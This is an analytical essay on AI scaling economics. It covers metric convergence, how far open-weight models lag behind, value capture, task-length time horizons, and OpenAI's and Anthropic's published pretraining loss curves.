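Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, take up this difficulty. The group includes all three authors of the earlier paper, and it now makes convergence depend on how we measure capability. Let P(C) be any measure of performance that never falls as compute rises. Suppose one developer's effective compute grows by a factor of a each year and another's by a larger factor b. Fogelson and colleagues call the measure "meek" if the difference

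P(b^t·C₀) − P(a^t·C₀)

always shrinks to zero as the years pass, and "mighty" if it does not.

Every measure with an upper bound is meek, because both developers approach the same limit. A measure without a bound is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute (given a mild condition on how smoothly it grows). The logarithms of the two developers' compute grow in proportion to t·log b and t·log a, so the difference between them keeps growing, but their ratio settles at log b / log a. Taking logarithms again turns that constant ratio into a constant difference, so log log C is the borderline case, where the gap neither closes nor grows. In practice, almost nothing grows that slowly without also having an upper bound.

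Percentage scores can't exceed 100%, so they flatten however much the models improve. This flattening can easily look like a law of nature, as it does in Shukla's *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025). Shukla draws an S-shaped curve through the scores of two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1, on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. The curve levels off near 95%. On this curve, ten times the compute adds about 12 percentage points around 10²⁵ operations, about 3 at 10²⁶, and less than 1 beyond 10²⁷. Shukla concludes that scale alone is no longer the path to AGI.

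But an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 95% has to give that result. Going from 90% to 95% halves the errors, and so does going from 95% to 97.5%, though the second step adds half as many points. The fit also wrongly uses an exponent of 0.34 for compute, which is the exponent for model size in the Chinchilla formula. Tenfold compute would then remove 54% of the reducible loss instead of about 30%, so the curve reaches its ceiling too soon. And one of the two models used to fix the curve, Claude Opus 4.1, has no published training compute. Epoch AI, which estimates such figures where it can, leaves that entry blank.

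Fogelson and colleagues show that many bounded measures have unbounded relatives. Suppose that a task consists of n steps, that the model fails each step with probability ε, and that a single failure ruins the task. The longest task it can complete with probability q has

n = log(q) / log(1 − ε)

steps, which for small ε is roughly proportional to 1/ε. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that under the Chinchilla law, halving the error rate takes about 90 times the compute. A model that starts with a 10% failure rate per step would then improve like this:

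| Training compute | Score on single steps | Gain in points | Steps completed in a row, half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | | 7 |
| 90 | 95% | 5 | 14 |
| 8,100 | 97.5% | 2.5 | 27 |
| 729,000 | 98.75% | 1.25 | 55 |

Both columns describe the same model, but the score is flattening while the length of task keeps doubling. A programmer who checks the code every few minutes cares about the score, and will notice less and less difference between an expensive model and a cheap one. Task length is what matters to a programmer who wants to hand over a whole project.

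METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Fogelson and colleagues use METR's figures to illustrate how far two measures of the frontier's lead can diverge. They assume that the horizon at 50% success doubles every seven months at the frontier and that a developer with a fixed budget follows the same path at a little over half the speed. Under these assumptions, the frontier's lead in success rate on one-hour tasks falls from about 13 percentage points at the start of 2030 to 1 point five years later. Over the same period, its lead in time horizon grows from about 300 hours to more than 100,000 hours. That last figure is a reason to treat the calculation as an illustration and not a forecast, which is how they describe it.

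Chess engines keep getting stronger with more compute, and their ratings against each other can keep rising for a very long time. But the chance of beating a human champion cannot exceed 100%, and an engine on a cheap phone is already close to that. There is therefore a reason to pay for a data center to beat other engines, but not to beat people.

An unbounded measure can still have steeply diminishing returns. In the table above, each doubling of task length takes 90 times the compute, so a developer who relies only on spending more soon runs out of money. METR's horizons have grown with much smaller increases in compute. At the growth rates that Fogelson and colleagues use, effective compute rises only about fourfold in the seven months it takes the horizon to double. Pretraining loss therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning presumably account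 for much of the rest, and they have their own costs.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models seem like a natural test of convergence, because many of their developers have less money than the frontier companies. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures their lag behind closed models with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, Raschka finds the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when the Chinese company Moonshot released its weights on November 4, 2026. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

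Those figures show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in early 2025 and Kimi K3 95 days in 2026. Epoch AI estimated similar average lags of three months, or about 7 points on its index of general capability, in October 2025 and four months, or 8 points, in May 2026.

Open-weight models lag further behind closed ones on some kinds of work. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Barry reported that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found a lag of four to seven months for the previous version, GLM-5.2, compared with six to ten for earlier models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four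 to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so public scores probably overstate how close open models are. Closed developers may also reach a score internally long before they release a model. The true lag is therefore likely to be longer than the headline figures.

A short lag does not confirm the theory of meek models. In that theory, progress in hardware eliminates the difference in loss for a developer with a fixed budget, but the developer falls further behind *in time* every year. With the growth rates of Gundlach and colleagues, the developer takes ten years to reach the effective compute that the frontier had after about five. A lag that stays at three or four months means that the effective compute of open-weight developers, or whatever substitutes for it, is growing about as fast as the frontier's.

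The gap in capability has not closed either. Epoch AI's figures of 7 and 8 points are too close together to show a change in either direction. Fogelson and colleagues give us reason to expect this, because they cite evidence that an index of this kind rises with the logarithm of compute and so has no ceiling. The theory fits the evidence better on the cost of running models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. A graphics card is close to a fixed budget for running models, so this finding shows that models do catch up when that budget is nearly constant.

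Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. It estimates that GPT-5, released 173 days earlier, took 6.6 × 10²⁵, about eleven times as many, though it labels that figure speculative. The two models scored 148 and 150 on Epoch AI's index, a difference within the margin of error. If methods become three times as efficient each year, progress over those 173 days accounts for a factor of only 1.7. Unless the estimates are badly wrong, Moonshot must have made up most of the difference in compute in other ways, which are harder to identify.

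One possibility is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Lohn describes an early case from 2023, in which Stanford researchers bought a few hundred dollars' worth of ChatGPT outputs and used them to train Alpaca, a small model that human judges found comparable. Other researchers then showed that Alpaca had picked up ChatGPT's style more than its knowledge, and later work improved the technique. American companies now accuse Chinese ones of distilling their models on a large scale. The Chinese commentator 佘宗明 (She Zongming, 2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, replies that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved even after those companies had strengthened their defenses, and that Moonshot credits the previous model's gains to its own architecture. This is evidence that Chinese developers do not rely on distillation alone, but it does not show how much they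 use it, because they could have collected outputs earlier or found a way around the defenses.

### Who gets the benefit

Fast imitation affects the economic limit to scaling because a developer invests for its private return, the profit it can keep, while society benefits from anyone who uses the model or a copy of the idea. This difference can determine whether a training run is worth funding. Suppose a run costs $1 billion and produces a model worth $10 billion a year to its users. The developer keeps $3 billion of that each year as profit until a free model of equal quality appears and competition removes it.

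If the free model takes a year to arrive, the developer makes a $2 billion profit. If it takes three months, the developer earns only $750 million and loses $250 million on the run. Users are no worse off in the second case, because they still have a model worth $10 billion a year and start paying less for it nine months sooner. The run would benefit society, but a developer that expected a free copy that soon would not pay for it.

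Imitators also save on research, since they know a method works before they pay to try it. They spend less on ideas that fail when the first developer reveals more through its products and papers.

Competition has not yet removed the profit so completely. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot launched the model in October at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis scored Kimi at 55 and Opus at 58 on its intelligence index. Anthropic was therefore charging twice as much for a three-point lead, although list prices do not show how many customers paid them or what the model cost to run. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was priced the same as Kimi, which suggests that price pressure is already strong for models below the very top.

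Fogelson and colleagues connect this to their distinction between bounded and unbounded metrics. If customers pay for something bounded, such as reliable answers to routine questions, an expensive lead is temporary because followers will eventually serve them just as well. The lead can last, and investment protects the developer's position, when customers pay for something unbounded, such as ever longer projects. In some markets, only rank matters. If a government contract goes to the best model even when the runner-up is nearly as good, a developer may pay a great deal for an improvement that hardly anyone would otherwise notice.

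Lambert's newsletter Interconnects describes a market with both kinds of demand. Prices fall steeply once an open model can do a task, but the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, and many people keep paying for those models. On this account, the frontier developer earns its return on new tasks in the months before others catch up, then has to spend again. The length of that period could change. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) suggests that closed developers may gain a clearer lead by training directly on user feedback, which a rival with few users cannot easily reproduce.

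## The view that shrinking returns are still worth paying for

Defenders of continued scaling mostly accept that each further reduction in loss of the same size costs many times more than the last. They argue the spending is still worthwhile because a small improvement in a model can be worth a great deal to its users.

### Returns that developers planned for

In November 2024 the economist Scott Sumner suggested on Econlib that language models were running into diminishing returns from data. He wrote that someone who had absorbed ten good economics textbooks would probably not even double their knowledge by reading a hundred more. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer and early advocate of scaling, replied in the comments that this should surprise nobody in AI, because returns had diminished from the start, researchers had measured how fast, and developers had used the resulting power laws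 to design their models. In a short post, *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, Branwen proposes that the phrase should mean results worse than those laws predict, which the first section called a shortfall.

By that standard, the disappointing models reported in late 2024 mattered only if something had gone wrong beyond the expected flattening, and the reports were too vague to show whether it had. A training run might have broken down, or produced a model that predicted text worse than expected. The model might have predicted text as well as expected but done no better on reasoning tests, or done better on tests without users noticing any improvement. Or developers might not have scaled up much. Branwen estimated that the jumps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had each taken about a hundred times the compute, so a model with only ten times GPT-4's compute should bring fairly subtle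 gains. GPT-4.5, which used roughly ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, fits that description.

Branwen also thought that developers could get far more data than critics assumed. They had trained on a few million books, while by his estimate Google Books held a few hundred million books' worth of text. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, left out Twitter. A company with a billion dollars could license newspaper archives or pay graduate students $20 an hour to write. This is a good answer to the claim that text has run out, but it partly supports the case for economic limits, since commissioned text costs much more than text copied from the web.

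Branwen is right that flattening is not new information if it was expected, but a developer can predict a cost accurately and still find it too high. He compares AI with computing in general, where a browser now uses more computation to animate a tab icon than engineers used to send people to the Moon. Returns to computation have clearly diminished, yet computers matter far more than they did. But computing could keep growing despite diminishing returns largely because each operation became so much cheaper, whereas AI has relied more on larger budgets than on cheaper computation.

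### Altman's three observations

In *Three Observations* (2025), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year. He also wrote that the social and economic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential", and he therefore saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future.

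The conclusion depends heavily on the third observation. Suppose that every tenfold increase in resources adds one unit of intelligence. If each unit added the same value, a developer would pay ten times as much each time for an equal gain. It would not be enough for value to rise somewhat faster than linearly, or even exponentially at a modest rate. If value doubled with each unit, ten times the spending would bring only twice the value. In general, if each unit multiplies value by m, then value V depends on resources R as

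V ∝ R^(log₁₀ m)

Value keeps pace with spending only if m is at least 10.

Super-exponential growth means that m keeps rising without limit, so value must eventually grow faster than spending, but this could take a long time. If successive units multiply value by 2, 4, 8 and 16, only the fourth raises value by a larger factor than spending. By then the developer is spending 10,000 times as much as at the start, for about 1,000 times the value. Altman offers no figures to show where AI is on such a curve, and his company depends on investors believing him. But CSET, which does not sell AI, also allows in its summary of Lohn's skeptical report that shrinking jumps in performance may continue to justify their cost, because a small improvement can sometimes unlock a valuable capability.

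### From step accuracy to task length

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, describe how a small improvement could have such a large effect. They rely on the relationship from the previous section, in which a single mistake ruins the whole task. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, the length of task that it finishes half the time is

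H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

H is about 69 steps at p = 0.99 and about 693 at p = 0.999. A test of single steps would show an improvement of less than one percentage point, but the model could handle tasks ten times as long.

Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, used the same reasoning in 2023 to argue that models that write one token after another were doomed because their errors would compound. Sinha and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion, because compounding also magnifies small improvements.

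To test this, they designed a task that required almost no knowledge or planning. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. On every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. They tested models with 4 to 32 billion parameters from two open-weight families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, without letting them write out any reasoning.

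All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, and the benefit of size did not seem to shrink. However, Sinha and colleagues declined to fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes in each family.

They also measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 managed a handful, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, managed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If errors were independent, Claude made about one error every 2,000 steps and GPT-5 about one every 10,000. On a test of single steps, these models would score 99.95% and 99.99%, a difference too small for most benchmarks to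 detect.

The largest gains came from reasoning, so the experiment supports spending on reinforcement learning and inference more strongly than on bigger pretraining runs. The form of the reasoning also mattered. When Sinha and colleagues had a Gemma3 model take a majority vote among many short answers, using as many tokens as one long chain of reasoning, it improved only slightly. Their task, adding numbers, is also very different from managing a project, and they acknowledge that success on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

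### Whether errors are independent

The same experiments show that the formula's assumptions are too simple. With a constant accuracy of 99%, Qwen3-32B should have lasted 69 turns. It failed within 15, which implies an average accuracy of about 95.5% at most, so its accuracy must have fallen along the way.

Sinha and colleagues looked for the cause by rewriting the models' earlier answers. When they made every earlier answer correct, the smaller models still did worse on turn 100 than on turn 1, but models with over 200 billion parameters barely declined. When they inserted mistakes, accuracy fell further, and using a larger model did not prevent this. They call this effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model tends to make more errors when it can see its own earlier ones. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, even when every previous answer was wrong. Self-conditioning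 may also matter outside the laboratory. From written descriptions of failures on three more realistic agent benchmarks, Sinha and colleagues judged that between 20% and 48% resembled self-conditioning.

Results on software tasks also depart from the formula. METR estimated that GPT-5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take people 2 hours and 17 minutes. If it had an even chance on every task of about that length, it would succeed in all of six attempts on only one task in 64. But according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and always failed on another third.

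The horizon at 80% success also supports this. Under the formula, it should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 32%, of the horizon at 50%, which would be 44 minutes for GPT-5. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's actual figure as 25 minutes.

Success therefore seems to depend largely on whether a model has the skills a task requires, and less on avoiding random slips. Retrying will not help a model that always fails a task, and slightly better reliability on each step may not help either. But one new skill could make many tasks possible at once. That would fit Altman's view of value, though such jumps are harder to predict than the formula suggests.

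### Time horizons in 2026

Horizons have grown quickly. In January, METR (2026) reported a long-run trend of doubling about every seven months, or a little over threefold a year. METR published newer measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold a year.

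This was faster than some well-informed people expected. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with only a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours, roughly a work week. By March she already thought this forecast was much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The comparison is rough because METR's new tasks differ from the old ones.

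Time horizons are growing tenfold a year while the cost of the largest training runs grows about 3.5-fold, which is the best evidence that scaling still brings large gains. But horizons are plotted against release dates, and some of the growth comes from better methods and longer reasoning, so the trend does not show how much a developer would have gained by only spending more.

The trend is also more certain than the individual horizon estimates. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the January test suite had measured human times, and METR considered the suite unreliable for results above 16 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time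 changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

The gain in ability needed to multiply a model's time horizon by ten depends on where the model starts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely rises between task lengths of about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the earlier growth in time horizons less impressive, but not the recent growth, because the leading models passed 30 minutes some time ago.

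A bigger problem for the economic argument is that METR's standard tasks are self-contained and easy to check. The November update added tasks that require judgment, such as designing new tests of AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, though newer models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. OpenAI also found that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite.

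Naam (2026) estimates this gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the longer horizons from an index of general capability, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. Impossible tasks could also distort the comparison, because no model could exceed 80% overall if nobody could complete a fifth of what employees ask for. But even a much smaller gap would matter to customers, who pay for help with their own work.

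### What buyers pay for and what developers keep

Sinha and colleagues conclude that further investment might be worth the cost if the length of tasks a model can complete indicates its economic value. They note that employers often pay people for their time, which suggests that a 40-hour task is worth 40 times as much as a one-hour task.

However, customers can divide many long jobs into short ones. Suppose a project would take a programmer 40 hours, and handing each part to a model and checking the result takes 15 minutes. A model that reliably completes one-hour tasks would need 40 handovers, which would take the programmer 10 hours and save 30. A model that completes eight-hour tasks would save another 8.75 hours, and one that can do the whole project would save only one hour more. In this example, each increase in task length saves less time than the one before, even if the models meet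 every prediction of the formula.

If nobody can divide the project, the first two models save nothing and the third saves nearly all 40 hours. METR tries to include long tasks of this kind, such as debugging a complex system where each fix reveals new problems. The case for paying more for longer horizons therefore depends on how much valuable work is hard to divide and whether models can do it outside a test.

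Developers must also keep enough of the value their models create, which fast imitation already makes difficult. Altman suggests that AI may resemble the transistor, whose gains are "very widely distributed" and whose makers few people think about. That would be good for society, but it would give investors less reason to fund a larger training run. If the price of a given capability falls tenfold a year, the developer has to recover its costs quickly or sell far more of it.

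## Whether pretraining has slowed: the evidence from loss figures

A larger pretraining run can be worthwhile only if it produces a better base model, which is the model before reinforcement learning. For years, outsiders could not tell whether the leading companies' base models were still improving, because the companies kept their pretraining losses secret. People relied on news reports and on how a few products were received. OpenAI published its losses in November 2026, and Anthropic followed in December. OpenAI's figures showed that its base models had barely improved between early 2023 and late 2025, and then improved quickly.

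### The slowdown of 2024 and 2025

After reports in late 2024 that AI companies were disappointed with their next models, headlines declared scaling dead. GPT-4.5 seemed to confirm this in February 2025, when it was poorly received despite using roughly ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer for *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI itself thought GPT-4.5 was worse at programming than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model.

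Earlier generations of GPT had each increased training compute a hundredfold, but GPT-5, released that August, probably used less than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Until reasoning models appeared in September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for the later stages. The new methods improved the later stages so much that a developer could cut pretraining compute about tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that had needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training would now need $20 million and $2 million. These figures are rough, and the saving varies by benchmark.

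OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time, the training data and the compute for experiments while Anthropic was ahead in programming. OpenAI was also short of chips. Another hundredfold increase in training compute over GPT-4 would have taken about 10²⁷ operations, which Josh You estimated would tie up at least 200,000 chips, and probably more, for months. OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and needed many of them to serve customers and run experiments.

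On this account, pretraining stalled because companies had better uses for their chips and money. This is the kind of economic limit Narayanan and Kapoor described, but it was likely to be temporary. Epoch AI cited an estimate that compute for the later stages of training was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, those stages would soon cost as much as pretraining, so Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

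### OpenAI's figures

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published loss figures for the company's base models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). All the models were tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of their training data. Pachocki published the figures to support agreed limits on development, under which companies would not go below a given loss until they could monitor their models well enough.

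The losses for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the table below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The rest come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The last column is Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Capability score |
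|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | |

A loss of 0.91 means the model gave the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 40%, and a loss of 0.732 means 48%. Code is more predictable than ordinary prose, so these losses are not comparable with Chinchilla's 1.94.

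Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, a model nearly three years older. Loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3, but GPT-5.5 only matched GPT-4.5. The first gains of 2026 therefore returned OpenAI to a level it had reached a year earlier and given up when it went back to smaller base models. The flat stretch thus partly reflects which models OpenAI chose to sell.

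It was probably not only a choice. The figures allow a rough check of whether GPT-4.5 fell short of the scaling law. Under an exponent of 0.155, ten times the compute removes 30% of the reducible loss. OpenAI has since reached a loss of 0.732 on this code, so the floor must be lower than that, and GPT-4's reducible loss must have been more than 0.91 − 0.732 = 0.178. With ten times the compute, GPT-4.5 should have reached 0.857 or lower. It reached 0.876, and the calculation leaves out two years of better methods, which should have lowered the loss further. This is weak evidence, because the exponent comes from ordinary text and may not hold for code, and the tenfold figure is an outside estimate. But it fits the reports that something had gone wrong beyond the expected flattening.

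In work for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) measured the change of pace in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They plotted the losses against release dates and fitted two straight lines, with a break in February 2026, to all the models except the unreleased one. Loss falls by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. Perplexity falls by 2% a year before the break and by 14% a year after it.

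The ratio of seven is uncertain. Only a few models came out after the break, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly four to ten. The slow line also starts with the large step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. In the two years from GPT-4 to o3, the loss fell by less than 0.01.

### Whether the measure is sound

Loss per token depends on the model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. Suppose the new tokenizer cuts the same code into 950 tokens instead of 1,000. Each token then carries more information, so an equally good model's loss per token rises from 0.91 to 0.96. An uncorrected change of that size would hide real progress between 2023 and 2025 and would be enough to explain GPT-4.5's apparent shortfall. It would not explain the drop in 2026 unless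 OpenAI had changed tokenizers again.

Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact. Recent models train on more code, so they may have improved more at predicting code than at predicting everything else. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the figures as confirmation that pretraining never stopped working. He also lists the amount of code in the training mix, the factor that worries Ord, among the unglamorous choices that might still bring gains.

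The best evidence comes from open-weight models, whose losses anyone can measure. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tested the base models behind 19 reasoning models on web text, code and miscellaneous data, all newer than the models' training data, and corrected for differences between tokenizers. Models with lower loss on one kind of text usually had lower loss on the others. This weakens Ord's objection but doesn't eliminate it, because OpenAI may have shifted its training mix further than these developers did. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the same curve for ordinary prose.

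### Anthropic's curve

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 scaling study, published his company's losses on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The numbers are about a third the size of OpenAI's, presumably because the test data or the units differ, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. 机器之心 lists these values:

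| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Fable 5.2, the strongest released model | autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
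| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by about 0.025 a year from then until April 2026, and by 0.043 a year after that if the November model is the end point. This acceleration is milder than OpenAI's, and much of it depends on the unreleased models. Companies have models before they release them, so mixing unreleased models with released ones makes recent progress look faster. Among released models alone, loss has fallen by 0.013 since April, which is not clearly faster than in the year before.

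Anthropic's loss curve also has no plateau as long as OpenAI's. Its loss fell 11% between March 2023 and February 2025, while the loss of OpenAI's standard models stayed close to 0.90. A general limit on pretraining in those years should have affected Anthropic too, so the long plateau seems specific to OpenAI.

### Why capability scores show no matching break

Loss began falling seven times faster, but the capability indices showed no comparable acceleration, as they should have if loss were a good guide to capability. The scores of OpenAI's models rose faster while the loss was flat. From GPT-4o in May 2024 to o3 in April 2025, they gained 22 points, or about 24 a year, with almost no change in loss. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, they gained 27 points in 19 months, or about 17 a year, while the loss fell by 0.141. Points at different heights on the index may not represent equal steps, but the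 mismatch between loss and scores is large.

Reinforcement learning explains the earlier period, because it improves a model without changing its pretraining loss. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had the same loss of 0.279, yet their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower than o3 despite having a clearly lower loss. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found a matching change of pace, with three of its four measures speeding up to roughly two or three times their earlier rate around the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was an index based on a test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on.

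Ivanov put a number on the share of progress that loss misses. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its loss and its release date:

score = α + β × loss + γ × date

Here γ is the yearly gain in score for models with the same loss. Ivanov estimates it at 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. About half of the progress (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%) would therefore have happened without any reduction in loss. He is unsure whether the result applies to closed models.

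Taken at face value, Ivanov's result makes 2026 harder to explain. If lower loss had been driving half of the growth in OpenAI's scores, speeding up that half sevenfold would have made total growth about four times as fast. METR offered a possible explanation on December 5, in a note it describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its usual reports. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. This could explain why OpenAI's loss breaks from its trend while neither the ECI nor the MCI (METR's own index, from the November update by Kinniment and colleagues) does.

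The idea is plausible because reasoning and agentic work both consist of writing many tokens, so a model that makes better use of long output can score higher at the same loss. If this caused most of the growth in scores in 2024 and 2025, and better base models contributed more in 2026, scores could rise steadily even as the cause changed. Anyone with access to the models could test this by comparing old and new ones at several fixed output lengths.

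The trend in loss is therefore poor evidence of whether capability has stalled or sped up. The loss can also mislead for technical reasons. Kaplan notes that changes such as a different schedule for the last part of training can make a model's loss look worse without harming the finished product.

### A delayed catch-up, or something new

In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI improved suddenly because it was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. In about March 2026, close to METR's break, OpenAI finished a new base model known as Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its technical problems, applied two years of ordinary improvements together, and then quickly scaled up a few times with the chips it had accumulated. GPT-6.2 Astra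 came five or six months after Spud, which is long enough for another training run, since outside estimates put the largest runs at three to four months. gw does not claim to have proved this, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

A calculation with the scaling law supports gw. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.5 and the exponent is again 0.155, moving from 0.904 to 0.761 takes about 17 times the effective compute. The combined trends in spending, hardware and methods from the first section increase effective compute about fifteenfold a year, so this is roughly one year of normal progress. If the floor is 0.6, the improvement takes 60 times the effective compute, or a year and a half of normal progress. OpenAI made it in less than a year, after almost three years in which its loss had hardly moved. On these assumptions, the existing trends can account for the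 speed of improvement in 2026, and the odd part of the curve is the plateau before it.

If gw is right, more computation must be part of the explanation, but it may not be the main part everywhere. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports, and many took far fewer. That is at most about ten times the compute used for GPT-4, which was released three years earlier. Kaplan credits better algorithms, which he believes now matter so much that a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, each operation would achieve 27 times as much after three years, which is enough to make his explanation plausible.

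AI-assisted research could have produced those better methods faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines this possibility, and the timing fits, because coding agents became much more capable just before the losses began to drop. But *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread still active in late 2026, points out that each company's rate of progress on the ECI roughly doubled once, OpenAI's in mid-to-late 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Agents were too weak to have caused OpenAI's speedup, so Anthropic's may simply reflect the same move to large-scale reinforcement learning, made a year later.

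That argument applies to capability scores but not to loss, because reinforcement learning happens after pretraining. The fall in OpenAI's loss must have come from pretraining, and the catch-up is the explanation with the most direct evidence. AI assistance may also have contributed. No one has reported a comparable backlog at Anthropic, yet the loss of its unreleased models fell from 0.238 to 0.225 in three months.

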